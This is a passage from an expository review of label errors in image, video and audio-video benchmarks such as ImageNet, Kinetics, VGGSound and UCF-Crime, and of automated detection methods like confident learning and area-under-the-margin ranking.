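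The annotators worked through the images by group rather than in random order. The team sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes per group, starting from WordNet's hierarchy and correcting many of the groups by hand. An annotator working on a group was likely to see easily confused classes together, which the original workers never did. The largest group was birds, with 59 classes, because the team found no good way to divide it.

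Before labelling any image in a group, the annotator had to look through the pictures in each class, read about the subject, and write a working definition in a shared table. The definition of "tennis ball" took one line. Other classes were less straightforward. WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as part of a cereal plant, for example, but the pictures were overwhelmingly of corn. The annotators discussed such cases with the researchers in a group chat, and where possible they changed the name or definition of the class instead of throwing out its images.

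Annotators then drew a box around each object in the images and gave it one or more class names. For each image, they could see up to five boxes proposed by an object detector and the 20 classes that a vision-language model ranked as most likely, each with example pictures. They could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. They could also press a "not sure" button to mark an object for later, or another button to record that no ImageNet class was present. The team asked annotators to prefer "not sure" if they had any doubt, to avoid discarding usable images.

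The annotator followed fixed rules for overlapping classes. If one class contained another, the annotator chose the narrower one and the software added the broader one. If one object was part of another, like a space bar on a keyboard, both labels counted. For near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", either label was acceptable.

To check consistency, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them. These tests and the group chat kept turning up cases that the rules didn't cover, such as whether to label a toy gun as a gun or count a face in a mirror. The team added tags for likenesses, reflections and objects identifiable only from text in the picture. It also revised class definitions and stopped asking annotators to label every tiny object in the background.

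The rules changed midway, so different images had been labelled under different rules. The team therefore began a second phase to recheck the finished images under the final rules. This time, annotators saw suggestions from newer models that handle both text and images, along with the definition of each suggested class. This phase was still under way when the team published its results, but the team expected only minor changes.

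### What ReImageNet found

ReImageNet's labels put more than one class in 33.3% of the images. The roughly 12% of original labels that the team calls wrong belong to 6,036 images where the original class was absent:

- 2,763 showed exactly one other ImageNet class.
- 1,387 showed several other classes.
- 1,886, or 3.8% of the full set, showed none.

Nearly a third of the wrong labels have no correct replacement on the list, and most of the others have a single obvious one.

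These figures depend on the team's decision to fit class definitions to the pictures, which can matter a lot for a class like "canoe". ImageNet has no kayak class, and Kisel and colleagues report that all 50 validation images for "canoe" show kayaks, while the training images are mainly of canoes, with many kayaks and some other boats. A canoeist usually kneels and uses a paddle with one blade, while a kayaker sits and uses a paddle with a blade at each end.

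By the dictionary definition, every validation label in the "canoe" class is wrong, and no other existing class fits the boats shown. If the auditor renames the class "kayak", every label is right. Either choice is defensible, but renaming the class changes its error rate from 100% to zero. When Kisel and colleagues gave the vision-language model OpenCLIP the name "kayak" instead of "canoe", its accuracy on the 50 images rose from 48% to 100%.

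Renaming also has a drawback. A classifier trained on ImageNet learns the class mostly from canoes, so a test with the new name measures how well it recognises a different boat from the one it mostly saw in training. Volkov and colleagues accept this limitation. They based their definitions on the validation images and make no claims about the training set. They would also have found more than 12% of labels wrong if they had held every class to its WordNet definition.

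### Why published error rates range from 6% to 20%

The teams looked at different images and counted different things. The table gives the main published figures and two calculated directly from published counts, the 10% for ReaL and the 13.8% for an earlier, partial version of ReImageNet that Kisel and colleagues described in March 2026.

| Rate | What counts as an error | Images behind the figure | Source |
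|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | Fewer than three of five workers chose the original label alone | All 50,000, but workers saw only the 5,440 that a tool had flagged | Northcutt and colleagues |
| 10% | The original label is not among the new labels | The 46,837 that kept a label; raters saw about half of the full set | Beyer and colleagues |
| 12.1% | The original class is absent, whether or not another class fits | All 50,000, seen by trained annotators | Volkov and colleagues |
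| 12.3% | Experts say that the animal is not the one named | 13,450 images of wild animals | Luccioni and Rolnick |
| 13.8% | As for the 12.1% figure | 31,250 images in 625 classes, with few hard-to-identify animals | Kisel and colleagues, 2026 |
| About 20% | The workers' label for the main object differs from the original | 10,000 images, ten per class | Tsipras and colleagues |
| About 20% | Unclear | Credited to the data of Northcutt and colleagues | Kisel and colleagues, 2024 |

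The lowest figure is only a lower bound, and the two highest are the least useful as error rates. In the study by Tsipras and colleagues, a label could be true of an image without naming its main object.

The other 20% figure is hard to explain. Kisel and colleagues attribute it to Northcutt and colleagues, whose own estimate was 5.8%. Requiring all five workers to agree would change the count but could not raise it to 20%, because the workers reviewed only 5,440 images. The rate would be 10.9% even if all of them were mislabelled. The 2026 paper repeats the 20% without this background, so a reader could easily mistake it for the original study's result.

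Counting images without a valid label as errors can raise the measured error rate by several points. In the ReaL data, about 4,670 images, or 9.3% of the full set, have new labels that don't include the original one. Adding the 3,163 images that ended up with no label raises the rate to 15.7%. In ReImageNet, counting unlabelled images raises it from 8.3% to 12.1%. The two groups of unlabelled images aren't equivalent, because an image could end up without a label in ReaL if its raters were unsure, while ReImageNet's annotators had to decide that no class was present.

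How an audit treats overlapping classes also affects which labels it counts as errors. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 11.9% of the wild animal classes overlap with another class. For example, a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, and ImageNet has a class for each. Suppose a picture of a meerkat is labelled "mongoose". An ecologist who answers yes or no should accept the label, and so should a team that adds broader classes automatically. But if workers have to pick one name per animal and choose "meerkat", the label looks wrong.

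The number of suggestions affects missing labels most. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) relabelled the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2. They showed annotators one classifier's 20 most likely classes, in groups of five, because they thought that eight suggestions might leave out valid labels. Two people labelled each image. If they disagreed, or left out the original label, a more experienced annotator revised the result. After this process, 47.88% of the images had at least two labels.

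Anzaku and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, apparently the one by Shankar and colleagues, which put the share of images showing several classes at 34.4% for a sample of ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for a sample of the original validation images. If that is the right study, its figure for the original images rose from 18.2% to 30.0% once people had added classes that the classifiers missed, which brought it close to ReImageNet's 33.3%. It seems likely that about a third of the validation images show several classes, and that the lower estimates mostly reflect short lists of suggestions. The true share depends on how large an object must be to count.

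### Limits of manual review

Careful review is slow and expensive. Shankar and colleagues did their own labelling partly because they could not expect anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images. The five labellers took a median of 26 seconds per image, but a few images took up to 40 minutes. Luccioni and Rolnick paid their experts about $50 an hour and spent nearly $10,000, or roughly 74 cents per image. Their experts judged the existing labels for all the animals but named the species only for birds.

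Training helps much more with objects than with animals. The five labellers in the study by Shankar and colleagues scored between 97% and 99% on the original validation images for the 590 object classes, and between 92% and 97% across all classes. All five mislabelled the same ten images, which showed nine dogs and a monkey. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the same group had decided which answers were correct.

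ReImageNet's annotators had the same weakness. They used iNaturalist, a website where experts confirm the species in wildlife photographs, but Volkov and colleagues say this may not be enough to separate similar species. There is some indirect evidence that the annotators missed errors. In the partial version, which left out most of the difficult wildlife, the original class was absent from 4,317 of 31,250 images. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 1,719 of 18,750 images, or 9.2%, for the other 375 classes. Those classes contain the animals that are hardest to identify, yet this rate is lower than the 12.3% of labels that the ecologists found wrong across wild animals in general.

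The evidence is weak, because at least 106 of those 375 classes are not wild animals and the team may have revised its earlier labels. Comparing ReImageNet with the ecologists' answers image by image would settle the question.

Even specialists cannot settle every label. The two who identified birds down to the species could do so for only 86.8% of the images, because the rest did not show the necessary features or the species look too much alike. One insect expert wrote to Luccioni and Rolnick about the class "cricket". The expert would not normally call a katydid a cricket, but noted that people in Britain call katydids "bush-crickets", so the label might be acceptable. Knowing more about insects would not settle the question, because the answer depends on what someone decides the class means.

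The annotators' background affects such decisions. ReImageNet's team came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and the paper names the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world, as unfamiliar to them. English usage also varies by country. In Britain, a weasel is one small species or a few, while Americans may use the word for the whole family, including minks and polecats. A shared definition keeps annotators consistent, but an error in it affects every image in the class.

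Suggestions can also influence which labels annotators choose. An annotator who sees "kayak" offered as an option may pick it without noticing the paddle, and one who doesn't see the right class may never think of it. Volkov and colleagues hid which model had made each suggestion so that annotators could not defer to a favourite, but they acknowledge that the suggestions may still have influenced the labels. This influence can be useful. In the partial version, annotators who saw GPT-4o's answers to disputed images adopted or added them about half the time. A team could measure the effect by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of images and comparing the labels.

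## Collecting and auditing video benchmarks

Most large video benchmarks began with the same kind of search as ImageNet, but video labels can go wrong in more ways. An uploader writes one title for a whole video that may last several minutes, while a benchmark such as Kinetics applies its label to a clip of about ten seconds. A video titled "Milking our cow" could open with a walk across a field, and a clip cut from the walk would show the cow but no milking.

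An action label also requires something to happen during the clip, so showing the right objects is not enough. A photograph of a wrapped gift can be labeled "present", but a clip should be labeled "opening present" only if somebody opens the gift before the clip ends. *Loss Knows Best* (2026), a paper on finding errors in video labels automatically, distinguishes labels that name the wrong thing from labels that come at the wrong time. Most videos have sound too, and the source of a sound may never appear on screen.

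### How Kinetics found and checked its clips

Kay and colleagues drew their list of actions from older datasets, motion-capture file titles and suggestions from crowd workers. For each action, they looked for YouTube videos with a matching title. They then had to find where in each video the action took place.

To choose clips, the team used image classifiers trained on how people used Google Image Search. If many people search for "climbing tree" and favour the same pictures, those pictures can be used to train a classifier to recognise that action. The classifier scored the frames of each video, and the team cut a clip extending five seconds either side of each of the two highest-scoring moments.

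This is better than cutting at random, but an image classifier processes one frame at a time, so it may not distinguish opening a present from holding one. Its training images also came from a search for much the same words as those matched against the video titles. If those words have two meanings, the classifier may have learned both.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then watched the clips without sound and said whether they could see a human performing the named action. They could answer yes, no or unsure, or report that the video did not play or showed no human. Voting stopped when three workers had given the same answer or five had voted, and a clip needed three yes votes to enter the dataset.

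Each worker saw 20 clips at a time, from different classes where possible, so that nobody had to work through a class with hardly any good clips. Two of the 20 had known answers, a check that the YLI-MED team also used on its reviewers. Workers who got fewer than half of these right saw a warning. Mixing the classes made it harder to notice when one class name covered two different things. ImageNet's workers could notice this because they saw 48 candidates for a class together, while a Kinetics worker who saw a single clip of "skipping" had nothing to compare it with.

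To save money, the team dropped classes with poor search results early. After workers had judged 20 clips of a class, the team removed the class if the share showing the action was below a threshold, typically 50% at the start. This is a rough test with only 20 clips. At a 50% threshold, a class in which 40% of the candidates are good has about a 24% chance of passing, and one with 60% has about a 13% chance of failing. The votes would still have removed most of the bad clips from a class that passed by luck, but the rule means that which actions the benchmark contains depends partly on query precision.

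The team also removed duplicates, because YouTube users often reuse footage in compilations and adverts. It first kept one approved clip per video, chosen at random, which removed around 20% of the approved clips. It then used a neural network to turn 25 frames of each clip into lists of numbers, averaged the lists, and treated clips with almost the same average as copies. Keeping one clip from each group of copies removed a further 15%.

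This comparison covered one class at a time, so two uploads of the same footage could both remain in the dataset under different labels, as copies of some photographs did in ImageNet.

### Class names that misled the search

Kay and colleagues found that specific action names worked much better than general ones. "Riding mule" returned far fewer wrong clips than "riding". "Skipping" returned clips of people skipping rope and skipping stones. Other names duplicated each other, like "riding motorbike" and "riding motorcycle", or described something that happens during many other actions, like "talking".

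The list of class names was so long that the team missed some of these problems when reading it. The team therefore trained action classifiers repeatedly as the dataset grew and listed the classes that the classifiers confused most often. Some pairs had names that were obviously similar when compared. For others, someone had to watch the clips to decide whether the classes overlapped or were just hard for the classifier to tell apart. The team merged some classes, split others and removed the remaining problem cases. Clips from a broad class could still serve as candidates for narrower ones. For example, the team split "gardening" into "watering plants", "trimming trees" and "planting trees" and sent the clips back to the workers.

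A list of a classifier's confusions is best at revealing overlap between two classes, because the classifier labels clips from one class as the other. It may miss a single class with two meanings. A classifier trained on "skipping" could learn to apply the label to both skipping rope and skipping stones, and its labels would then match the dataset's for both kinds of clip.

Finally, the team sorted the clips in each class by the classifier's confidence and reviewed them manually, concentrating on the lowest-scoring ones, where it often found wrong labels. This is a sensible way to find scattered mistakes in limited time, but it doesn't help find clips that show a second meaning of the class name if the classifier has learned that meaning too.

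*A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019), which describes a later, larger version, gives more detail about this review. In earlier years, the researchers had gone through the animated thumbnails of every class themselves, with a list of the classes that a classifier might confuse it with. If there was a "diving" class, for example, they tried to remove diving clips from "jumping into pool". This was so laborious that they tried to give it to crowd workers for the 2019 version.

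The same paper reports each class's yield, the share of candidate clips that at least three workers accepted. Yield depends partly on whether people use the search phrase to describe their videos and partly on how specific the phrase is. "Acting in play" is ambiguous even in English, and the automatic translations of it that the team used as extra queries were completely wrong.

### Label noise in real Kinetics clips

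Gatti, Jenni and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong labels remain in part of Kinetics as a side result of *Gen2Balance*. They trained action classifiers partly on AI-generated videos and tested whether people could recognise the actions in them. For comparison, they ran the same test on real training clips from 100 Kinetics classes.

In each task, a participant saw the name of an action, three correctly labelled examples and five more clips. One to five of the five came from the named class, and any others came from different classes. The participant had to select every clip that showed the action, without knowing how many there were. For the generated videos, eight people completed 500 tasks. Gatti and colleagues do not report how many tasks used real clips, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the real-clip result.

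Accuracy was 92% for the real clips and 87% for the generated ones. Participants' only mistakes were rejecting clips that officially belonged to the class. In most of the rejected real clips that the researchers show, the right objects appeared but the action didn't. One showed a wrapped present but nobody opening it, and another showed cows in a field but nobody milking them. A third kind of clip was too dark to make out. Under the Kinetics rules, at least three workers had said yes to each of these clips.

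The share of wrong labels may be higher than 8%, depending on how the team calculated accuracy. If it counted all five answers in every task, the easy rejections of clips from other classes raised the score. With one to five matching clips equally likely, an average of three would match. An 8% error rate over all answers would then mean that participants rejected about 13% of the clips from the named class, though some of those rejections may have been the participants' mistakes.

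Neither figure applies to Kinetics as a whole, because Gatti and colleagues prioritised actions that people can recognise only from movement. Those are the classes where a still frame that looks right is most likely to mislead an image classifier.

### YouTube-8M and its missing labels

YouTube-8M labels whole videos, so its builders did not have to locate clips within them. YouTube's annotation system generated the labels from metadata and similar signals, and people only helped to choose the list of topics. Three raters judged how hard each topic would be to recognise from the visuals alone, and Abu-El-Haija and colleagues kept the topics that seemed recognisable without an expert.

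The team had three raters check each of over 8,000 randomly chosen test videos and found that the dataset's labels had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 14.5%. The precision is perhaps no worse than that of ordinary human labelling, because raters typically agree only about 80% of the time on similar tasks. Some of the labels that the raters rejected may have been right.

The 14.5% recall implies that the raters saw far more topics in the videos than the dataset records. A YouTube-8M video has 1.8 labels on average, of which about 1.4 are correct if the precision is 78.8%. If those 1.4 labels are 14.5% of the topics that apply, the average video has nearly ten topics.

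Suppose ten topics apply to a video but the dataset records only "mountain biking". A model whose first guess is "bicycle" gets no credit, even though the raters would accept that answer. More complete labels should therefore raise the share of videos for which the model's first guess is counted as right.

Missing labels can also make a score too high. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues used a second measure that takes as many of the model's guesses as the video has labels and calculates the share that are right. If the dataset records one topic for a video and the raters list ten, the model needs only one correct guess for a perfect score against the dataset's labels, but has to name all ten topics for a perfect score against the raters' list.

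The table compares three models that combine a video's frames in different ways. The figures for the dataset's own labels come from the validation set, so the two sets of labels also cover different videos.

| Model | First guess right, dataset's labels | First guess right, raters' labels | Equal number of guesses right, dataset's labels | Equal number of guesses right, raters' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
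| Deep bag of frames | 62.7% | 68.6% | 55.1% | 29.0% |
| LSTM | 64.5% | 69.1% | 57.3% | 30.5% |
| Mixture of experts | 63.3% | 70.1% | 55.8% | 29.1% |

With the raters' labels, the first measure rises by about five to seven points and the second falls by almost half. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues conclude that the dataset's labels are still reliable enough to compare models, because the models' order stays fairly similar. However, the LSTM has the most correct first guesses under the dataset's labels, and the mixture of experts has the most under the raters' labels, each by only about one point.

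The models match the recorded labels far more often than you would expect from the low recall. A model that named one of the ten correct topics at random would match the record only about one time in seven. The models do better partly because the dataset records the main topics, which are probably easier to guess. They also trained on labels from the same annotation system, so they could learn which topics it tends to record. A model trained on other data could recognize a bicycle equally well but would lack this advantage.

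### VGGSound's automatic checks

For VGGSound, Chen and colleagues wanted to collect, with little human effort, clips in which the source of each sound is visible. They started with 600 class names and narrowed the results in stages.

| Stage | What happened | Classes left | Videos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The team searched YouTube for class names, synonyms and translations | 600 | 1,000,000 |
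| Picture check | An image classifier looked for frames that fit the class | 470 | 550,000 |
| Sound check | A sound classifier rejected unwanted speech and music | 390 | 260,000 |
| Final cleaning | People checked 20 clips per class, and classifiers filtered the rest | 309 | 200,000 |

The picture check used existing image classifiers. For "cat meowing", the team could use the "cat" classifier, but about half of the sounds had no such match. For these, the team used a language model's numerical representations of words to find the 20 image classes closest in meaning to the sound's name, and accepted frames that matched any of them. For "hail", these classes included "nature reserve" and "thunderstorm", so a frame showing a nature reserve in fine weather could pass.

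The sound check distinguished only speech, music and everything else. It rejected "dog barking" clips that contained speech or music, but allowed music in "playing bass guitar" clips. Chen and colleagues chose not to test for the labelled sound itself at this stage, because a classifier might have thrown out correct but unusual examples. A video of a quiet dog beside a running lawnmower could therefore pass both checks for "dog barking".

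At the final stage, people watched and listened to 20 clips from each class, and the team kept the class if at least half were correct. A class could therefore pass with many wrong clips, which sound classifiers then had to remove. The team later restored some of the rejected clips because they looked like accepted ones. This was meant to recover correct sounds mixed with other noise, but it could also restore wrong clips, since a quiet dog looks much like a barking one. People checked only about 8,000 clips in total, so nobody had listened to most of the finished dataset.

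Newer collections still rely heavily on models. *GenAV-1.5M* (2026), which drew its list of sounds partly from VGGSound, started with about 26 million candidate clips and used separate models to check the sound, the picture and the match between them. The third check could catch a clip that shows a dog but has no barking.

### The VGGSounder audit

Zverev and colleagues relabelled the VGGSound test set and published the result as VGGSounder. First, four computer vision experts built a small reference set by labelling randomly chosen test clips until every class had appeared, which took 417 clips. They marked every class they could see or hear, including the separate instruments in background music. A majority vote determined the final labels.

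The original label was absent from 102 of the 417 clips, or 24.46%. For a simple random sample of this size, the 95% interval would be 20.6% to 28.8%. The real uncertainty may differ slightly, because the need to cover every class influenced how many clips the experts labelled. The original label was the only class present in just 71 clips, and the experts added an average of 1.39 labels per clip.

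The paper also counts the original class as correct in 283 clips, audible in 39, visible in 22 and absent in 102. These counts add up to 446, 29 more than the number of clips, so either some categories overlap or some counts are wrong.

One expert then checked whether the original label was audible, visible or both in each of the 15,446 test clips. This produced the figure of 48.43%, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of clips with "misaligned modalities", meaning that the labelled class is missing from either the sound or the picture, while in the appendix it is the share with either an incorrect label or misaligned modalities.

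The appendix is probably right. If the 48.43% counted only clips with a mismatch, the clips with an absent label would have to be added to it. If those were as common as in the reference set (24.46%), nearly three quarters of the test set would have some defect. But the experts called the original class correct in 68% of the reference clips.

Even on the appendix's reading, the figure is higher than expected from the reference set. In that set, 134 clips (32%) were not counted as correct, and the absent, audible and visible counts add up to at most 163 (39%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The single expert may have been stricter than the majority of four, and nobody else checked the whole set in the same way, so about 25% is the better-supported estimate of labels that are simply wrong.

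To find the missing labels, the team compiled a short list of suggestions for each clip from the original label, the predictions of six models and a few very common classes such as "wind noise" and "male speech, man speaking". The lists averaged 30 suggestions per clip and included 93% of the labels in the reference set. The team chose its method using that same set, so the share is probably slightly lower for other clips. Workers on Mechanical Turk then marked each suggestion as audible, visible, both or neither, and could add missing classes.

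Each batch of 20 clips contained two from the reference set. The team rejected a batch if the worker's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on those two clips was below 25%. This threshold is low. If a clip has three correct labels, a worker who selects five labels and gets only one right still scores 25%.

The crowd labels needed a lot of correction. At least three people reviewed every clip, and a statistical method gave more weight to the more reliable reviewers. Volunteers with computer science backgrounds then corrected the labels on 3,616 clips that an automatic check had flagged. The statistical method had also deleted too many labels for common sounds, such as wind and speech, so the team used one of Google's Gemini models to suggest which ones to restore, and accepted all the suggestions after checking them.

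VGGSounder's finished labels have an F1 score of 0.68 against the reference set, averaged over the classes. This score is noisy because most classes can have only a few reference clips, but it suggests that the new labels still differ from the experts' in many places. VGGSounder is better than the original labels for identifying what else is in a clip, but treating every disagreement with it as an error would be risky.

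More than a quarter of the labels in VGGSounder name something that is audible but not visible in the clip, and very few name something that is only visible. About 40% of the clips have background music, a voice-over or still images instead of video. All three are common on YouTube, and VGGSound's image check could easily miss them because it used single frames and did not test where the sound came from.

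Completing the labels made a large difference to some models' scores. Labels added by people raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, given both sound and picture, by 27.6 percentage points, counting a clip as correct if any of the model's answers matched. Automatically adding broader classes and synonyms, such as "tympani" for "timpani", raised it by only 2.1 points.

The original test clips remain in use. *AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for editing video and sound together, takes all its clips from the VGGSound test set, though it first filters them with automatic scores.

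### Crimes that the camera does not show

Another problem with surveillance footage is that a label can be true even when nothing in the video proves it. UCF-Crime contains 950 videos of crimes or other incidents and 950 ordinary videos. *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024) describes how ten trained annotators searched the video sites YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages. They left out edited videos, pranks, compilations, news footage and anything from a handheld camera.

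For *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), new annotators sorted all 950 incident videos into the 13 official categories or "normal", without knowing that every video was supposed to contain an incident. They labeled as normal at least 30% of the videos in each of the categories "stealing", "shoplifting" and "burglary".

In one of these videos, a person puts clothes into a bag and walks out of view, perhaps to pay. In another, a group carries things out of a house with no sign of a break-in. Liu and colleagues accept that the crimes took place but say a viewer cannot know this without being told. The uploader presumably knew, and the search found the video through the uploader's words. The benchmark therefore marks a model wrong for answering "normal", even though that is the answer the footage best supports.

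Many surveillance benchmarks also record when an incident starts and ends, so that researchers can score a model on every frame. Liu and colleagues compared four sets of these times, including the original set, for the test videos of three datasets. In UCF-Crime, the median standard deviation between annotators was half a second for the start of an incident and 5.8 seconds for its end. Annotators mostly agreed about when a crime or accident began but disagreed about whether to count the aftermath as part of it.

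*Cog-VADU* (2026) takes the broader view and labels effects such as smoke or people collapsing after a gunshot. It also labels repeated incidents that the original annotators missed. Together, these additions increased the number of frames labelled abnormal by 39.1% in UCF-Crime and by 22.5% in XD-Violence, a collection of violent and ordinary scenes from films, news and online videos. Leaving out the repeated incidents was an error by any standard, but an annotator who thinks an explosion ends before the smoke clears would not consider the unlabelled smoke an error.

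The XD-Violence labels closely match human judgment on the simpler question of whether a clip shows violence. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), one annotator judged 100 clips, was unsure about three, and agreed with the label on 95 of the other 97 (97.9%). The 95% interval for the disagreement rate is 0.6% to 7.2%. In both disagreements, the annotator saw violence in a clip that the dataset labels normal. A second annotator judged 50 clips, was unsure about two, and agreed with the label on the other 48.

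## How automated label-error detection works

Automated detectors all compare an item's label with other evidence about the item and flag it for human review if the two disagree. The evidence may be a classifier's prediction, the labels of similar items, or a vision-language model's answer to a question.

A detector can only find a label error if the evidence it relies on doesn't contain the same error. A classifier trained on images from the same search may therefore miss that search's systematic errors.

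### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that uses the existing labels and a classifier's probability for every class on every item. The classifier must not have trained on the items it scores, because it could have memorised their labels. Auditors usually ensure this with cross-validation. They split the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three, use it to predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has predictions.

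For test sets, Northcutt and colleagues got the best results by training a model on the training set, then fine-tuning it on the test set with cross-validation. For ImageNet, they used a published model that had not been trained on the validation images.

The method then has four steps:

1. For each class, average the probability that the model gives the class on items carrying that label. This average is the class's threshold.
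2. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and count the item under the most probable of them. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the item out.
3. Put the counts in a table, with the existing labels as rows and the apparent classes as columns. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that label. This is the noise table, and the cells where row and column differ give the estimated number of wrong labels.
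4. For each item, subtract the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the existing label. Rank the items by this margin, lowest first, and flag as many as the noise table says are wrong.

Here is an invented example with 12 images.

| Image | Existing label | Tabby | Tiger cat | Tiger | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tabby | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | Tabby |
| B | Tabby | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | Tabby |
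| C | Tabby | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | – |
| D | Tabby | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | Tiger cat |
| E | Tiger cat | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Tiger cat |
| F | Tiger cat | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Tiger cat |
| G | Tiger cat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | Tiger |
| H | Tiger cat | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | Tabby |
| I | Tiger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Tiger |
| J | Tiger | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | Tiger |
| K | Tiger | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | – |
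| L | Tiger | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | – |

The thresholds are 0.65 for "tabby", 0.40 for "tiger cat" and 0.95 for "tiger". Three images don't reach any threshold, so the method scales up the rows for "tabby" and "tiger".

| Existing label | Apparently tabby | Apparently tiger cat | Apparently tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Tiger cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tiger | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The estimated number of wrong labels is 1.33 + 1 + 1, or 3.33 out of 12, a noise rate of 28%. The method flags the three images with the lowest margins, G (−0.94), H (−0.42) and D (0.02).

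G is a clear error. D is more doubtful, because the model's top prediction agrees with the existing label. The method counts D as a tiger cat because the model gives that class a probability of 0.48, above the 0.40 it averages on images labeled tiger cat. Per-class thresholds like this correct for a model that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others, but they can produce false alarms where two classes overlap.

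The ranking makes the method less sensitive to small mistakes in the probabilities. If the model had given G a probability of 0.94 for "tiger", G would have missed the threshold and the estimated noise rate would have dropped to 22%, but G would still have had the lowest margin.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if the model's probabilities are accurate enough and the errors meet certain conditions. The main condition is that the chance of a particular wrong label depends only on the item's true class. For example, leopard images may be mislabeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard image must have the same chance of being mislabeled "jaguar".

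Search errors often break this rule. A search for "kit fox" is more likely to return a young red fox than an adult one, because "kit" also means a young fox. A classifier can learn the same association from its training images and give the wrong label a high probability.

The method can still find a systematic error if the correct class has enough images. Kisel and colleagues estimate that about 300 of ImageNet's training images labelled "tiger cat" show tigers, compared with nearly 1,300 labelled "tiger". A classifier that can't tell the two groups apart will learn that a picture of a tiger is labelled "tiger" about four times in five, so it will predict "tiger" even for the images labelled "tiger cat". ImageNet has no kayak class, so no correctly labelled images outweigh the mislabelled kayaks.

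The noise table can also reveal faults in the list of classes. In ImageNet's training set, Northcutt and colleagues counted 645 images labelled "projectile" that the model classified as missiles, and 433 labelled "missile" that it classified as projectiles. Confusion in both directions suggests that the classes overlap. The model also classified 416 images labelled "horned viper" as sidewinders.

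The estimated noise rate depends heavily on the classifier. In *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, Kertész (2021) ran confident learning on the 50,000 validation images with each of ten models. The method flagged 13,716 labels using SqueezeNet, a small network with 56% accuracy, and 4,658 using a version of EfficientNet with 81% accuracy. The labels were the same in each run, so much of the difference must come from the models' own mistakes. Kertész changed a label only if at least half of the models flagged it and they suggested no more than two different replacements.

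Images that fit no class are a difficult case. If the model spreads its probability thinly over many classes, the image reaches no threshold and isn't counted in the noise table. The ranking may still flag it, because its existing label has a low probability. Northcutt and colleagues sent flagged ImageNet images to workers, and in 293 of them most workers saw neither the existing label nor the suggested one, though some of these images presumably belonged to a third class.

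An auditor who doesn't need a noise rate can use a simpler ranking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* describes averaging the probabilities that 66 classifiers assign to each ImageNet label and reviewing the labels with the lowest averages first. More than half of those lowest-ranked labels were wrong.

### Margins during training

A network that trains for long enough can memorise almost any label, so its final predictions on its own training data are little help in finding wrong labels. How those predictions changed during training can be more informative. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture of a bird labelled "dog". Each time the network trains on this picture, its prediction shifts slightly towards "dog". But it also trains on many correctly labelled birds, which shift its predictions for similar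 pictures towards "bird". Because there are more of these, the network usually predicts "bird" at first. It fits the wrong label only later, by memorising details of that one picture.

To measure this, Pleiss and colleagues record the network's raw score for every class, before it converts the scores into probabilities. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, they calculate a margin:

margin = score for the existing label − highest score for any other class

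The area under the margin (AUM) is the average of these margins over all epochs. If the margins for the mislabelled bird over four epochs are −3, −2, −1 and 2, its AUM is −1, even though the network confidently predicts "dog" by the last epoch.

A negative AUM isn't enough to flag an item, because some correctly labelled items are also hard to learn. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 were wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. The researchers therefore find a cutoff for each dataset by adding errors of their own:

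1. They invent an extra class and move a random selection of training items into it, about as many as an average class contains. All of these items now have a wrong label.
2. They train the network, stopping at the point where it would normally begin to learn in smaller steps, before it has memorised much.
3. They flag every other item whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the planted errors.
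4. They repeat the process with different planted items, so that the first group gets checked too.

The two shortened runs take about as much computing as one ordinary training run.

WebVision is a useful test because its labels come from Google and Flickr searches and nobody checked them. In a subset of 50 classes and about 100,000 images, the method flagged 17.8% of the images. Removing them before training a new network reduced its error rate from 21.4% to 19.8%. This suggests that many of the flagged images were mislabeled, though it doesn't show how many.

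The method works less well on systematic errors. Suppose 40% of all bird pictures are labelled "dog" and the rest are correct. The network learns to give any bird about a 60% chance of being labelled "bird" and a 40% chance of "dog". Because 40% is a fairly high probability, the margin for a bird labelled "dog" isn't very low. The planted errors have much lower margins, since the network gives the invented class little probability, so the cutoff is too low to catch the mislabelled birds.

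Pleiss and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40% label errors of two kinds. The table gives a network's error rate on clean test images.

| Training images | Labels changed at random | Labels changed to one fixed other class |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Without the flagged ones | 12.5% | 41.3% |
| Without any wrong labels | 9.7% | 10.8% |

The cleaning achieved almost nothing at higher rates of fixed errors, but it worked well when only 20% of labels were wrong in this way. The researchers think that higher rates are uncommon in practice. That may be true of a dataset as a whole, but search errors can concentrate in a few classes. If nearly every young fox in a dataset is labelled "kit fox", the network has almost no correctly labelled pictures of young foxes to learn from.

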